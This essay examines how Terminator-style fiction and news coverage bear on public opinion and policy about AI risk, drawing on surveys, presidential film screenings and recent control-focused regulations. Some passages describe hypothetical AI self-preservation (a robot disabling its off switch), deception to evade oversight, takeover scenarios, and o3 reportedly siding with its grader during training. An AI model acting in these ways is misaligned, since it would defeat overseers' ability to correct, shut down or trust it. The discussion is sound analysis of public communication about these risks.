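The Bayes factor in the first row makes chance a very unlikely explanation for the shift in opinions, but it measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the shift. The result about safety testing is less secure, because participants answered different questions before and after reading. If the later questions were more likely to get gloomy answers, confidence would have fallen whatever people had read. The comparison between the two kinds of wording doesn't have this problem, since both groups answered the same questions.

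The experiment suggests that what a text claims about AI matters more than whether it uses human-like words, which is some reassurance for journalists who write that a model "thinks". But the experiment didn't test the awakening story, because saying that a model makes decisions is very different from saying that it woke up and wants to live. The Doomsday packet wasn't fiction either. The warning had no clear effect on the belief that people could lose control of AI, which is the belief one would most expect Skynet to strengthen.

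Film images may have more effect when they accompany an argument. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 experiment by some of the same researchers. The experiment paired texts presenting AI as either progress or a danger with pictures of either friendly robots or menacing machines such as Skynet. Support for AI was lowest among people who saw a menacing picture with a text about danger, and highest among those who saw a friendly picture with a text about progress. A Terminator picture above an article about AI catastrophe might therefore strengthen the article's warning, at least briefly.

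### What years of viewing go with

Young and Carpenter did find that people who had seen a lot of science fiction films were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and even more opposed if they had just gone through the list of films. The researchers decided at random who saw the list first, so the second result is some evidence that memories of films influence these viewers. But it held only for the most devoted fans, and a pattern in a small part of the sample of 1,000 is more likely to be a fluke than one in the whole sample.

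People can oppose armed robots without fearing AI in general. Brewer and colleagues asked about AI itself. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and surveyed 1,205 of them again that fall, which gives better evidence about cause than a single survey does. Each time, people said how far they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

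Science fiction viewing had no significant overall relationship with support for AI in either analysis. In the first survey, each step up the viewing frequency scale was associated with 0.04 points more support. When the researchers looked at changes between the two surveys, the increase was 0.02 points.

The overall figure could hide opposite effects in different groups, and the researchers found some sign of this. The table shows the support their statistical model predicted for the fall, after adjusting for each person's earlier opinion and background.

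| | Doesn't watch science fiction | Watches it regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Never follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Regularly follows technology news | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Never talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Regularly talks about technology | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Fans who followed technology news became more favorable to AI than other people did, while fans who often talked about technology became less favorable. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which is mostly positive, makes the menacing films seem implausible, and that people talk more about those films because they are more dramatic. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody recorded the conversations. These patterns explained less than one percent of the differences in people's later opinions.

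In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) asked 1,222 Americans where they got their information about AI. Those who got some of it from entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world. Of the 455 people who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically, 108 (24 percent) said AI could take over the world, compared with 33 (19 percent) of the 175 who thought it doesn't.

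Nader and colleagues treat this as a significant relationship, but a gap of five percentage points between groups of this size could easily be chance. Among people who took a side on AI's future, 83 percent of those who found the portrayals realistic were optimistic, compared with 64 percent of those who found them unrealistic. This makes some sense, because entertainment includes friendly robots like R2-D2 and Wall-E as well as Skynet. The result also means that finding the portrayals realistic can't simply be a measure of fear.

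These surveys count against the idea that watching more science fiction generally makes people more afraid of AI, but they can't rule out that the films affect everyone, including people who don't watch them. The Terminator may be so familiar from jokes, headlines and advertisements that someone who never watches science fiction knows the plot almost as well as a fan. Comparing the two would then show no difference even if the films had frightened the whole country. Scharre was wondering about this larger effect, and measuring it would require a comparison with a society that had never heard of killer robots.

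A slow influence on everyone still wouldn't easily explain quick changes, such as the rise in Americans' worry about AI between the Sentience Institute's 2021 and 2023 surveys. The films had been around for decades by then, and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a more obvious cause. But the films may have affected how people interpreted ChatGPT, and these studies could not have detected that because their surveys of viewers all predate it.

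### What people say they are afraid of

Asking people directly what they fear, and why, avoids some of these difficulties. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports a British survey in which 1,078 people responded to eight short statements about what AI might do, based on Cave and Dihal's four hopes and four fears. For each statement, they said whether they had heard the idea before, how concerned or excited it made them, and how likely they thought it was to come true. The table shows the results for the four fears.

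| What AI might do | Had heard it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make us over-reliant on machines and replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Make us prefer its company to other people's | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Enhance our bodies until we are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

More people worried about machines replacing them than overpowering them, though the difference is modest. The statement about powerful computers was meant to represent the fear of an uprising, but it doesn't mention consciousness, rebellion or killing. Someone who agreed that it was likely could have been thinking of Skynet, Bostrom's paperclip-maker or a large technology company's data centers.

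Familiarity and concern were only loosely related in these results. Only 20 percent had heard that people might come to prefer AI's company, yet it worried as many people as the much more familiar idea of being replaced. So an idea can alarm people the first time they hear it, without years of stories beforehand. Cave and colleagues didn't report whether people who had heard that computers might overpower us were more worried about it than people who hadn't, which would be a simple check on the influence of stories.

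People in lower social grades, who tend to have less education and income, were less likely to have heard this idea (39 percent, compared with 47 percent in higher grades). This surprised the researchers because British tabloids often put a picture of a Terminator next to harmless AI news.

Open-ended questions are useful here because they don't prompt people to think of a robot uprising. Of the 622 people who told Cave and colleagues how they would describe AI to a friend, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. Two of those named *The Terminator*, and six named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, a film about a robot boy who wants his mother to love him. Nearly 8 percent expressed anxiety, although the question only asked for a description, and 36 answers were little more than a word such as "scary" or "creepy".

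Brewer and colleagues asked Americans for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Eleven percent of the 1,936 respondents mentioned science fiction, including 35 people who named the Terminator or Skynet. Thirteen percent mentioned harmful or uncontrollable effects of AI. Of these, 56 wrote about the end of the world or a takeover, 39 about surveillance and 38 about lost jobs.

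The people who mentioned science fiction were mostly different from those who mentioned danger, and only about 1 percent of the sample mentioned both. People who mentioned danger were less supportive of AI, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but those who mentioned science fiction were no less supportive than anyone else.

In Young and Carpenter's survey, people who explained their opposition to autonomous weapons rarely cited science fiction. They gave moral and philosophical reasons, or worried about how the weapons would work in battle. This is fairly good evidence that the public doesn't confuse films with reality, but people don't always know where their beliefs come from. Someone who writes that a machine should never decide to kill may have first thought about the question while watching a film.

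Many more people know the awakening story than believe it. About 35 percent of Nader and colleagues' respondents associated AI in entertainment with self-aware robots, but only 7 percent thought that AI could feel emotions. Nineteen percent thought AI could take over the world, so at least some of them thought a machine without feelings could do so. Far more thought it could replace human jobs (51 percent) or carry out surveillance (44 percent).

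The researchers also showed clips from *Terminator 2* to small discussion groups of students and university staff. Only one participant called doomsday scenarios realistic, and this person said a real one would look nothing like the films. The participant described a superintelligent AI that was "extremely stupid in another way" and would destroy the world by accident while trying to optimize some product, which is close to the paperclip scenario.

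Most of these answers come from 2020 or earlier, when few people had talked to a capable chatbot. Opinion may have become more pessimistic since. In 2020, 49 percent of Nader and colleagues' respondents were optimistic about AI's future, while *The guarded engagement loop* (2026) cites a 2025 report in which only 39 percent of Americans were optimistic about AI. The surveys may have worded their questions differently, so the drop is only suggestive, and neither figure shows what the pessimists feared.

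### Whether the news is to blame

Some people who work on AI blame journalists more than film-makers. According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, computer scientists privately complain that coverage is relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots. The researcher Zachary Lipton publicly called much of the coverage "sensationalised crap", though he was complaining about misinformation in general.

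Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, tested the belief that negative coverage and pictures of the Terminator cause public concern about AI. They call this belief the "Terminator Syndrome" because it can "terminate" discussion between scientists, journalists and the public before it starts. For example, a scientist who expects every reporter to write about killer robots may stop talking to them.

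One study used a Google program that scores text as positive or negative to analyze news about AI from 1956 to 2018, and found no support for the claim that the coverage was negative. This is good evidence against the view that AI news is mostly alarming, but it doesn't show whether the alarming articles frighten their readers. The program also scores only words, so a cheerful article illustrated with a picture of the Terminator would still count as positive.

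Newer studies have more mixed findings. In *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Paluch (2026) analyzed 14,752 articles from 14 American news outlets. The articles' emotional tone became slightly more negative over the period, but their language about the future became more positive. The release of ChatGPT didn't produce a reliable overall change in either. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* (2026) examined 1,466 news items and described a shift from concern to optimism after ChatGPT came out.

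Headlines may be gloomier than the articles under them. In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia!*, Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) analyzed nearly 70,000 headlines about AI and found that fearful language was persistent. A worldwide study cited in *The guarded engagement loop* found that most headlines were neutral, but that negative ones outnumbered positive ones. Many people read only the headline, so its tone could matter more than the tone of the article.

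Samuel and colleagues go further and write that such coverage "profoundly shapes public perception", but their evidence consists of headlines, which can't show an effect on readers. Brewer and colleagues studied readers and found that people who followed technology news almost every day became more supportive of AI over six months, by about a third of a point compared with people who seldom followed it.

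They also compared the public's answers with 114 news stories from the same months of 2020. Of the stories, 55 percent presented AI as progress and 33 percent as a danger. The public was gloomier, with 9 percent mentioning progress and 13 percent mentioning danger. People who watched more science fiction were no more likely than others to mention danger.

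## What the story has done to policymakers

A survey of a thousand people can easily miss a film's effect on one viewer, which may matter a good deal if that viewer is the president of the United States. A film could draw officials' attention to a problem they would otherwise have ignored, give them words for a problem they already had, or give them an excuse to dismiss a problem as fantasy. Telling these effects apart requires knowing what an official saw, what changed afterward and whether it would have changed anyway.

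### Reagan and *WarGames*

*WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a world war, opened across the United States on June 3, 1983. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the next night. *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) reconstructs what followed from interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library.

The next Wednesday, Reagan met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks. He described the plot in detail and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey returned a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think." Fifteen months after that, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on computer security.

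Reagan's diary entry for that Wednesday (Reagan, 1983, *Diary Entry*) records the arms discussion and a visit from a champion basketball team but doesn't mention the film. The omission is weak evidence, since a one-paragraph entry leaves out most of what a president says in a day.

Kaplan's own account shows that specialists had been worried for years. In 1967 Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, wrote that once many people could connect to a computer from outside, a skilled intruder could get into its files. The screenwriters of *WarGames* later asked Ware whether their plot was plausible. He told them that military computers were supposed to be closed to outside callers, but some officers left a connection open so they could work from home on weekends. Senior officials had mostly ignored Ware, but his warning reached Reagan through the film.

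The declassified history of the NSA, the American agency that intercepts foreign communications, describes a long buildup of government concern about computer security. In a 1972 security check, testers took control of a military intelligence system from a remote terminal. The Defense Department set up a computer security center in January 1981. Congress was also considering a computer crime bill before the film came out, and the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a September 1982 hearing on it.

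A CIA file, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), shows where the film might have made a difference. It contains an early draft of the directive and a cover note dated September 7, 1983. According to the note, Kenneth deGraffenreid of the National Security Council staff had gathered a small group to rewrite President Carter's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on August 29, about eleven weeks after Vessey gave his answer. The NSA's draft added computers, which the note describes as a significant change to the directive's scope.

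The timing fits Kaplan's account, but neither the note nor the draft mentions *WarGames* or Reagan's question. The NSA's history attributes the directive to Soviet eavesdropping, fear of computer break-ins, lobbying by deGraffenreid's circle and the exposure of John Walker's spy ring. The Walker case can't have been a cause, because the same history dates his arrest to May 1985, eight months after Reagan signed. So neither explanation is complete. A new directive was probably coming anyway, because officials had been fighting over control of communications security since Carter's time. The film may have sped it up or helped get computers included.

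The film did not make Reagan's government afraid of thinking machines. The White House directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), concerns interception and "unauthorized electronic access" by foreign nations, terrorists and criminals. Nothing in the published text concerns a computer that acts on its own. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2018) similarly argues that the film reinforced Reagan's views on nuclear weapons but did not change them.

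The directive didn't last long in its original form. Representative Jack Brooks of Texas distrusted the idea of a spy agency overseeing civilian computers, and in 1987 Congress passed a law that gave most of that job to the Commerce Department.

### Biden and the Entity

Forty years later, Joe Biden also watched a film about a dangerous computer at Camp David. The villain of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, the Entity, sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported the screening in *Biden signing new AI order* for the Associated Press on October 30, 2023, the day Biden signed a long executive order on AI.

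Their source was Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, who had watched the film with him. Reed said that if Biden hadn't been worried about AI already, the film showed him "plenty more to worry about". Reed was joking a little, and his sentence implies that Biden was already concerned. In the Fortune article *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden’s new order*, Hagy and Jones (2023) wrote that the film had helped inspire the order, but noted that the order had been months in the making and that it was unclear when Biden saw the film.

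In June, before the film opened on July 12, Biden met civil society advocates at a San Francisco hotel to talk about AI and told them, "Take as long as you need." In the months before the order, his science advisers devoted two meetings to AI and his Cabinet discussed it at two more. He also questioned technology executives. Reed said Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had heard software turn three seconds of someone's voice into a whole fake conversation.

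Those demonstrations match the order better than the film does. Boak and O'Brien report that fake images and sounds led Biden to prioritize labels for AI-generated content, and that he wanted to protect older people from callers imitating their relatives. The Entity also fakes what people see and hear, so the film may have made this worry more vivid. But Biden would almost certainly have signed a very similar order without seeing the film.

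This order didn't last either. Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

### The Terminator conundrum

At the Brookings Institution in Washington on January 21, 2016, General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the American armed forces, used a film title to name a problem he already had. The "Terminator conundrum" was the question of what happens when a weapon that can kill is "empowered by artificial intelligence". In *Vice Chairman*, the military's own report of the talk, Garamone presents it as a call for public discussion of new technologies.

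In remarks printed by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Selva was willing to have a weapon learn what a target looks like to its sensors and then find it, but he insisted that a human must decide whether to attack. He also asked how anyone would know "what is in the vehicle's mind", adding that he was "presuming for the moment" that people could build a vehicle with a mind. He was asking how to predict what a weapon would do, and that question would be just as urgent if the vehicle felt nothing.

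The Defense Department's rules predate Selva's phrase, and no change in them can be traced to it. Defense One's *As AI advances, military leaders mull the 'Terminator conundrum'* (2016) reported that the rules already required a human operator to order any strike. The rules, issued in 2012, set a looser requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department kept that wording when it revised them in 2023.

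Later in 2016, Selva worried about a "Terminator" with great complexity and "no conscience", according to the Washington Free Beacon. He wanted some international limit on such weapons but said he didn't know what it would be. His fear is nearly the reverse of the awakening story, since his machine is dangerous because it lacks a conscience.

The idea of an awakening came from journalists. Mulrine Grobe (2016) wrote in the Christian Science Monitor article *Pentagon is worrying about 'Terminator' coming true. Seriously* that Selva thought it wasn't too far-fetched for a Skynet-style network to become self-aware, see humans as the enemy and attack. The article quoted him as saying that "we're a decade or so away from that capability". He appears to have meant autonomy, but a reader could easily have concluded that a general had predicted conscious machines by about 2026.

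Selva wasn't the only officer to talk this way. ICDS's *On Science Fiction and Warfare* (2018) quotes Sir Andrew Pulford, then head of the Royal Air Force, as predicting a "Terminator 2-type world" in which machines would make their own decisions. Like Selva, he didn't mention machines having feelings.

### Campaigners and their killer robots

The campaign against such weapons is called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a film-like name that makes it a good place to look for Hollywood's influence. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter (2016) interviewed leading campaigners at length and observed key events. These methods can show how people in a movement use science fiction, which a survey can't, but not whether governments would have acted without the films.

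Carpenter was more interested in how stories shape what an issue means to the people arguing about it than in simple cause and effect. Early in the project, in the Duck of Minerva blog post *Friday Nerd Blegging* (2013), she went through a list of possible effects that two other scholars had drawn up. A story may determine how officials see a subject they know nothing about. More modestly, stories may give people background knowledge, make a policy's appeal more vivid or prepare an audience to accept it. Carpenter had trouble telling some of these effects apart in practice, and the remarks of Selva and Pulford are hard to sort for the same reason.

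Her example was a satirical *Terminator* video by Tom Malinowski, who had been the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, the organization leading the campaign. He made it on his own behalf, as part of a legal debate in which he argued for caution about autonomous weapons. Carpenter suggested that such jokes might serve another purpose by calming an angry argument and reminding both sides that they were fellow nerds.

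She also noted that most of the science fiction framing came from the media and independent bloggers, not from the campaign's member organizations. The organizations didn't avoid it entirely, though. In 2014 the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, published pieces titled "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" and "Robocop Hits the Right Messages".

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations that year, and ICDS credits public-interest groups with starting the debate. The films probably helped the groups get press coverage. But some of the same groups had already won treaties against landmines and cluster bombs without the help of such films. Calling the weapons "killer robots" also made no significant difference to public opinion in a later survey experiment by Carpenter and Young, summarized in Good Authority.

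### What the rules of 2025 and 2026 cover

The awakening story seems not to have shaped policy, since the main texts on advanced AI deal with what a system can do and whether people can still control it, rather than whether it is conscious. Biden's order required companies to report on certain powerful models, defined partly by whether they could help people escape human oversight or do so themselves through deception. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European code of practice, the two sets of rules that already oblige developers to deal with loss of control, are more detailed. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced systems for government evaluation.

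| Text | What its authors treat as the danger |
|---|---|
| Reagan's directive (1984) | Foreign states, terrorists or criminals getting into computers |
| Biden's executive order (2023) | Among other things, a model that evades human control by deception |
| California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) | Among other things, a model that evades its developer's or user's control and contributes to mass casualties or enormous damage |
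| European code of practice (2025) | Among other things, people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill (2025) | Among other things, a system that deceives its operators or undermines shutdown |

An inspector could apply any of these without a theory of consciousness. The last four also cover much of what Skynet does, including resisting shutdown and escaping its operators' control, but they don't cover its becoming self-aware at 2:14 a.m.

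More recent federal proposals follow the same approach. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, compared three of them, none of which is law yet, in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). All three would set up government evaluations and let officials block dangerous models, and one would make developers liable when a model harms outsiders in ways nobody intended. In China, the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi published an essay in November 2026 warning that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay is also about capability and control, though its language is alarming for a party journal.

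Some lawmakers have tried to deny AI sentience in law. Ohio's House Bill 469, from 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood, so that their owners and developers remain responsible for any harm. Its sponsor was worried about people blaming a machine, which is a real problem but has little to do with an AI uprising.

### Skynet as an argument for and against rules

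Politicians still mention Skynet in speeches, where they don't need to define their terms. In June 2025 Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, said she wouldn't vote for Skynet, objecting to a clause in a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. Greene's phrase was memorable, but the clause would very likely have failed without her, because state officials of both parties had been fighting it to keep their powers.

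The Associated Press article on "Skynet Day", which ABC News carried in July 2026, says that American officials sometimes use "Terminator" terms to frame the ethics of military AI. Its only example is Selva, from ten years earlier. This is weak evidence, but it fits the impression that officials occasionally use the films' vocabulary and mostly use other terms in their work.

The vocabulary can also work against regulation. In its April 2018 report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, a House of Lords committee described AI in popular culture as "light-years away" from the more mundane reality. Many witnesses told the committee that Hollywood and sensational reporting gave the public too negative a view of AI. Some also complained that such stories drew attention away from immediate threats and toward remote ones such as superintelligence.

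The committee was right about the AI of 2018, which mostly sorted, recommended and translated things. But a description of current technology is a poor guide to how seriously to take a future risk, and a government that had dismissed superintelligence as a Hollywood idea would have had little reason to prepare for it. Britain changed course after ChatGPT came out, although *The Terminator* was as famous as before. In November 2023 it hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that mentioned "unintended issues of control".

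The science fiction label may still slow policymaking. In February 2026, after California and the European Union had already written rules about loss of control, the Institute for Security and Technology observed that policy circles often treat it as close to science fiction. Nobody has measured how many officials have ignored a briefing for this reason, and it would be hard to do because there are no records of meetings that never took place. Without such records, this may be both the films' largest effect on policy and the one with the least evidence. The well-documented cases show officials who were already worried, or whose staff were, and who used a film as a quick way to say so.

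The Lords committee said that ministers should explain the risks of AI to the public themselves. It did not ask the government to correct the films or the newspapers, and it said ministers shouldn't interfere in how journalists report on AI or try to promote an entirely positive view of it.

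## How communicators have tried to correct the story

For years, people who worry about AI have been correcting the story told in films, mostly by describing something that does harm without waking up, or without meaning to, and suggesting that advanced AI could be dangerous in the same way.

Communicators keep the awakening story's claim about capability, because the danger depends on it. The table shows which of the story's other three claims they dispute with their best-known comparisons.

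| Comparison | Against consciousness? | Against a will of its own? | Against hostility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless car that hits you, or a missile that chases you | Yes | Yes | No |
| An AI that neither hates you nor loves you | No | No | Yes |
| The paperclip maximizer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ants in the path of a dam | No | No | Yes |
| The robot that fetches coffee | No | Yes | Yes |
| The chess program that beats you | No | No | No |

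Most of the corrections are aimed at the idea of a hostile AI. Only the car and missile examples deal directly with consciousness, which is odd, since the awakening distinguishes this story from others about dangerous machines.

### What the comparisons explain, and how people misread them

The physicist Max Tegmark wrote *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* for the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded. He was tired of headlines about robots rising up, illustrated with armed metal monsters. He joked that such articles were impressive for summing up exactly the scenario that AI researchers don't worry about. He argued that if a driverless car hits you, it makes no difference to you whether the car felt anything. And if a heat-seeking missile were chasing you, you probably wouldn't dismiss the danger on the grounds that machines can't have goals.

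The missile is a good counterexample to the idea that only a living or conscious thing can pursue something. But somebody built it to kill and fired it, so a listener could conclude that the real danger is people using AI as a weapon. The missile also does what its makers wanted, so it can't illustrate misalignment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI since the early 2000s, wrote what is probably the most quoted correction. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, adding that people are made of atoms it could use for something else. The sentence ends a passage about an AI that can rearrange matter at the molecular level and so does not need robot armies.

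Yudkowsky also used the atoms example to explain instrumental convergence to the economist Bryan Caplan. He wrote that leaving people alive has an opportunity cost for a machine that makes paperclips. This was easier to follow than his more formal statement of the orthogonality thesis. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs aren't "automatically nice", but found the rest of that statement too "jargony" to know whether he agreed.

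Taken literally, though, the famous sentence about atoms gives an AI only a weak reason to kill people, because they make up less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass and would supply very little raw material. An AI with a large project would more plausibly kill people by using up what they need to live, or because they might try to stop it, and a listener who knows only the famous sentence won't hear about either possibility.

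The paperclip maximizer comes from a paper about how different an AI could be from people. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) warned that imagining a superintelligence as a kind of person leads to many misconceptions. He wrote that humans rarely make willing slaves, but a superintelligence could have the goal of serving humanity and no desire to free itself. It could equally have the sole goal of making paperclips and resist any attempt to change that goal. Most retellings leave out the willing servant. Later in the paper, Bostrom describes a scenario in which well-meaning programmers make a mistake and the machine turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

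People misread the paperclip example in at least three ways. Some, including Pinker, have thought the machine is too stupid to be dangerous. *Squiggle Maximizer*, a page on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people write about AI risk, concedes that the behavior "may seem more like super-stupidity than super-intelligence." It answers that filling the universe with paperclips would be stupid for us, because we value life, love and variety, but not for a system that values only paperclips. In Gizmodo's *Everything You Know About Artificial Intelligence is Wrong*, a 2016 list of myths, Peter McIntyre of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute replies more simply that people understand fairly well what mice want and still set traps for them.

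Others take the example as a forecast. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) opens with the claim that humanity's end may come from a superintelligence that "just wants more paper clips", and only then explains that Bostrom invented it to expose flaws in how people imagine such machines. Examples of this type make poor forecasts. The LessWrong page also describes an AI that sets out to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and converts all available matter into computer processors. AI did help to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, without converting all available matter into processors. This doesn't refute the argument, because the systems involved could not have taken over the planet, but someone who had taken the example as a prediction could fairly say that it had failed.

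The third misreading explains the page's strange title. According to LessWrong, many people thought the lesson was that someone had told an AI to make paperclips. Yudkowsky has since said he meant that people give the AI a different goal and it ends up pursuing one that looks arbitrary to them, such as making tiny squiggle-shaped molecules. Calling the first version a misreading is a little unfair, since programmers do make that mistake in Bostrom's paper. But the distinction matters because choosing a goal carefully is little help if the system may never adopt it. The experiments on o3, which increasingly sided with its grader during training, are closer to that problem. The new name avoids the confusion but means nothing to most people.

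Tegmark's list also includes an analogy to ants. People don't generally hate ants, he wrote, but if we want to build a hydroelectric dam and there is an anthill in the way, too bad for the ants. The analogy is easy to remember and explains well how AI could harm people without hating them. But dam builders are conscious and have plans of their own, so a listener can still picture an awakened machine. The analogy also leaves out that people, unlike the ants, design the system that might harm them and could decide not to build it. Some listeners might also find it reassuring that ants are still numerous.

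Stuart Russell is blunter about the films, and in Scientific American he calls Hollywood's theory of "spontaneously evil machine consciousness" "just silly." He instead describes a robot that disables its off switch because it can't fetch coffee if someone turns it off. The example shows how something like self-preservation could come from an ordinary task. But the robot sounds like a faulty household appliance, so LeCun's reply that a competent designer would fix it seems natural.

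Russell writes that such a machine has "a wish to preserve its own existence" and can't achieve its purpose if it is "dead". He immediately explains that the wish isn't innate and that nobody put it there, but a hurried reader could easily remember only the wish.

The chess analogy answers a different objection, that nobody can say how an AI would defeat humanity. The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence*, its current introduction to the subject, points out that a chess program beats human players without relying on any specific move. A beginner who plays one can't predict how they will lose but can be fairly sure that they will. So being unable to say how a catastrophe would happen isn't evidence of safety. The analogy can sound like an evasion, though, and it doesn't explain why an AI would work against us, as the rules of chess require opponents to do.

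### Lists, pictures and a book that leaves consciousness out

Anyone can write a list of myths about AI, and such lists can contradict each other about whether to fear it. ITIF (2016), a Washington think tank that promotes technological innovation, published one that treated "it's going to kill us" as a myth and warned that such fears could hold back economic and social progress. Gizmodo's list from the same year gave "We should not be afraid of AI" as a myth.

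Gizmodo's list usefully quotes Murray Shanahan, a roboticist at Imperial College London, who says that people use the word "consciousness" for several attributes that "come bundled together in humans" and that a machine might have only some of them. But the article then says that an advanced AI will be no more aware of itself than a rock or a calculator. Nobody knows whether that is true, and the argument for AI danger doesn't depend on it. Only the point that the danger doesn't depend on consciousness corrects the story, but communicators can easily go from making that point to claiming that the machine isn't conscious.

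Such lists also go out of date. Tegmark assures readers in his list that most people who worry about superhuman AI think it is at least decades away. That was useful to tell skeptics at the time, but Christiano now thinks a takeover could come within three years.

Other people have tried to change the pictures used to illustrate AI. Better Images of AI, a project that began in 2021, offers free illustrations to replace the usual humanoid robots and glowing blue brains. Kanta Dihal, who studied hopes and fears about AI with Stephen Cave, co-wrote its guide for people who make or choose pictures of AI. The American experiment that paired articles with pictures of Skynet gives some reason to think the choice of picture matters. But it compared menacing robots with friendly ones, so it doesn't show what would happen if editors used no robots.

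Editors don't always want to give up the old style. Nieman Lab opened its 2024 article on AI hype with David Reid, an AI professor at Liverpool Hope University, rating media reporting on AI at about two out of ten. The site illustrated the article with an AI-generated picture of newspapers feeding a "dystopian AI hype machine", adding in the caption that "irony is fun".

Since 2023, the Associated Press has advised journalists to avoid language that gives AI systems human characteristics. Its "Skynet Day" article mostly followed this advice but still compared OpenAI's agents to HAL, so careful wording alone can't keep the awakening story out of the news. It may not change opinion much either, since human-like wording made little difference in the 2026 experiment by Hou and colleagues.

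Yudkowsky and Nate Soares took another approach by leaving machine consciousness out of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone if people built it with anything like present methods. An online supplement, *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, answers "Not necessarily" and calls consciousness a separate topic.

The supplement separates three things people could mean when they ask whether a dog named Rover is conscious: whether he really understands anything, whether he knows about himself, and whether he has experiences. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be extremely good at understanding itself, but guess that it won't need experiences to do so. They compare this to a robot arm, which works without the blood a human arm needs. They think today's AIs are probably not conscious, but say they become less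 certain every year.

They add that none of these guesses is important to their argument. This makes their answer more robust than Gizmodo's, because someone who accepts it and later comes to believe that a chatbot has feelings has no reason to revise their estimate of the danger. But the book doesn't correct readers who expect Skynet to wake up, and they have to go to the website for that.

### Whether to say that AI danger is like *The Terminator*

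In March 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper discussed AI risk on the podcast *The Weeds*. The host, Matt Yglesias, played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked, "is that for real?" Piper replied that science fiction had damaged work on AI risk. If people think of robots that develop "a deep loathing for humanity" and arrive with guns, she said, they will naturally find the idea ridiculous.

Communicators have usually responded by rejecting the Hollywood version of the danger. The podcaster Sam Harris called it a "cartoon fear" in a 2018 conversation with Yudkowsky, who said that everyone was annoyed with journalists for putting a picture of the Terminator on every article. Dylan Matthews wrote an article for Vox titled "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier."

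skluug collected these examples in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, and argued that all four were wrong to reject the comparison. The honest reply to Yglesias, in skluug's view, was "Yes. That is for real", apart from the time travel. The case for worry is that AI may become more powerful than people and may not share our goals, and both are true of Skynet. A real superintelligence wouldn't give the heroes a fair fight, but that makes the danger "worse than Terminator", not unlike it.

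The post's best argument is that when an expert says AI danger is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describes machines that wipe out humanity, listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the expert is hiding something. The denial doesn't make the idea sound less crazy, since people find the film silly largely because an AI exterminates humanity in it. skluug also thinks that many experts reject the comparison because it embarrasses them, when they should be asking whether it is accurate.

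Matthews's article shows how trying to avoid the story of *The Terminator* can distort an explanation. He described one of Christiano's scenarios, in which AI systems seek influence, and took this to mean that they would persuade people. Christiano replied that he had meant all kinds of influence and that "controls the military" was a central example, which is much closer to the film. Matthews also misdescribed the film's plot, saying that people built Skynet to slaughter people. In a comment under the post, the writer, apparently Matthews, admits that he hadn't seen the film in a while.

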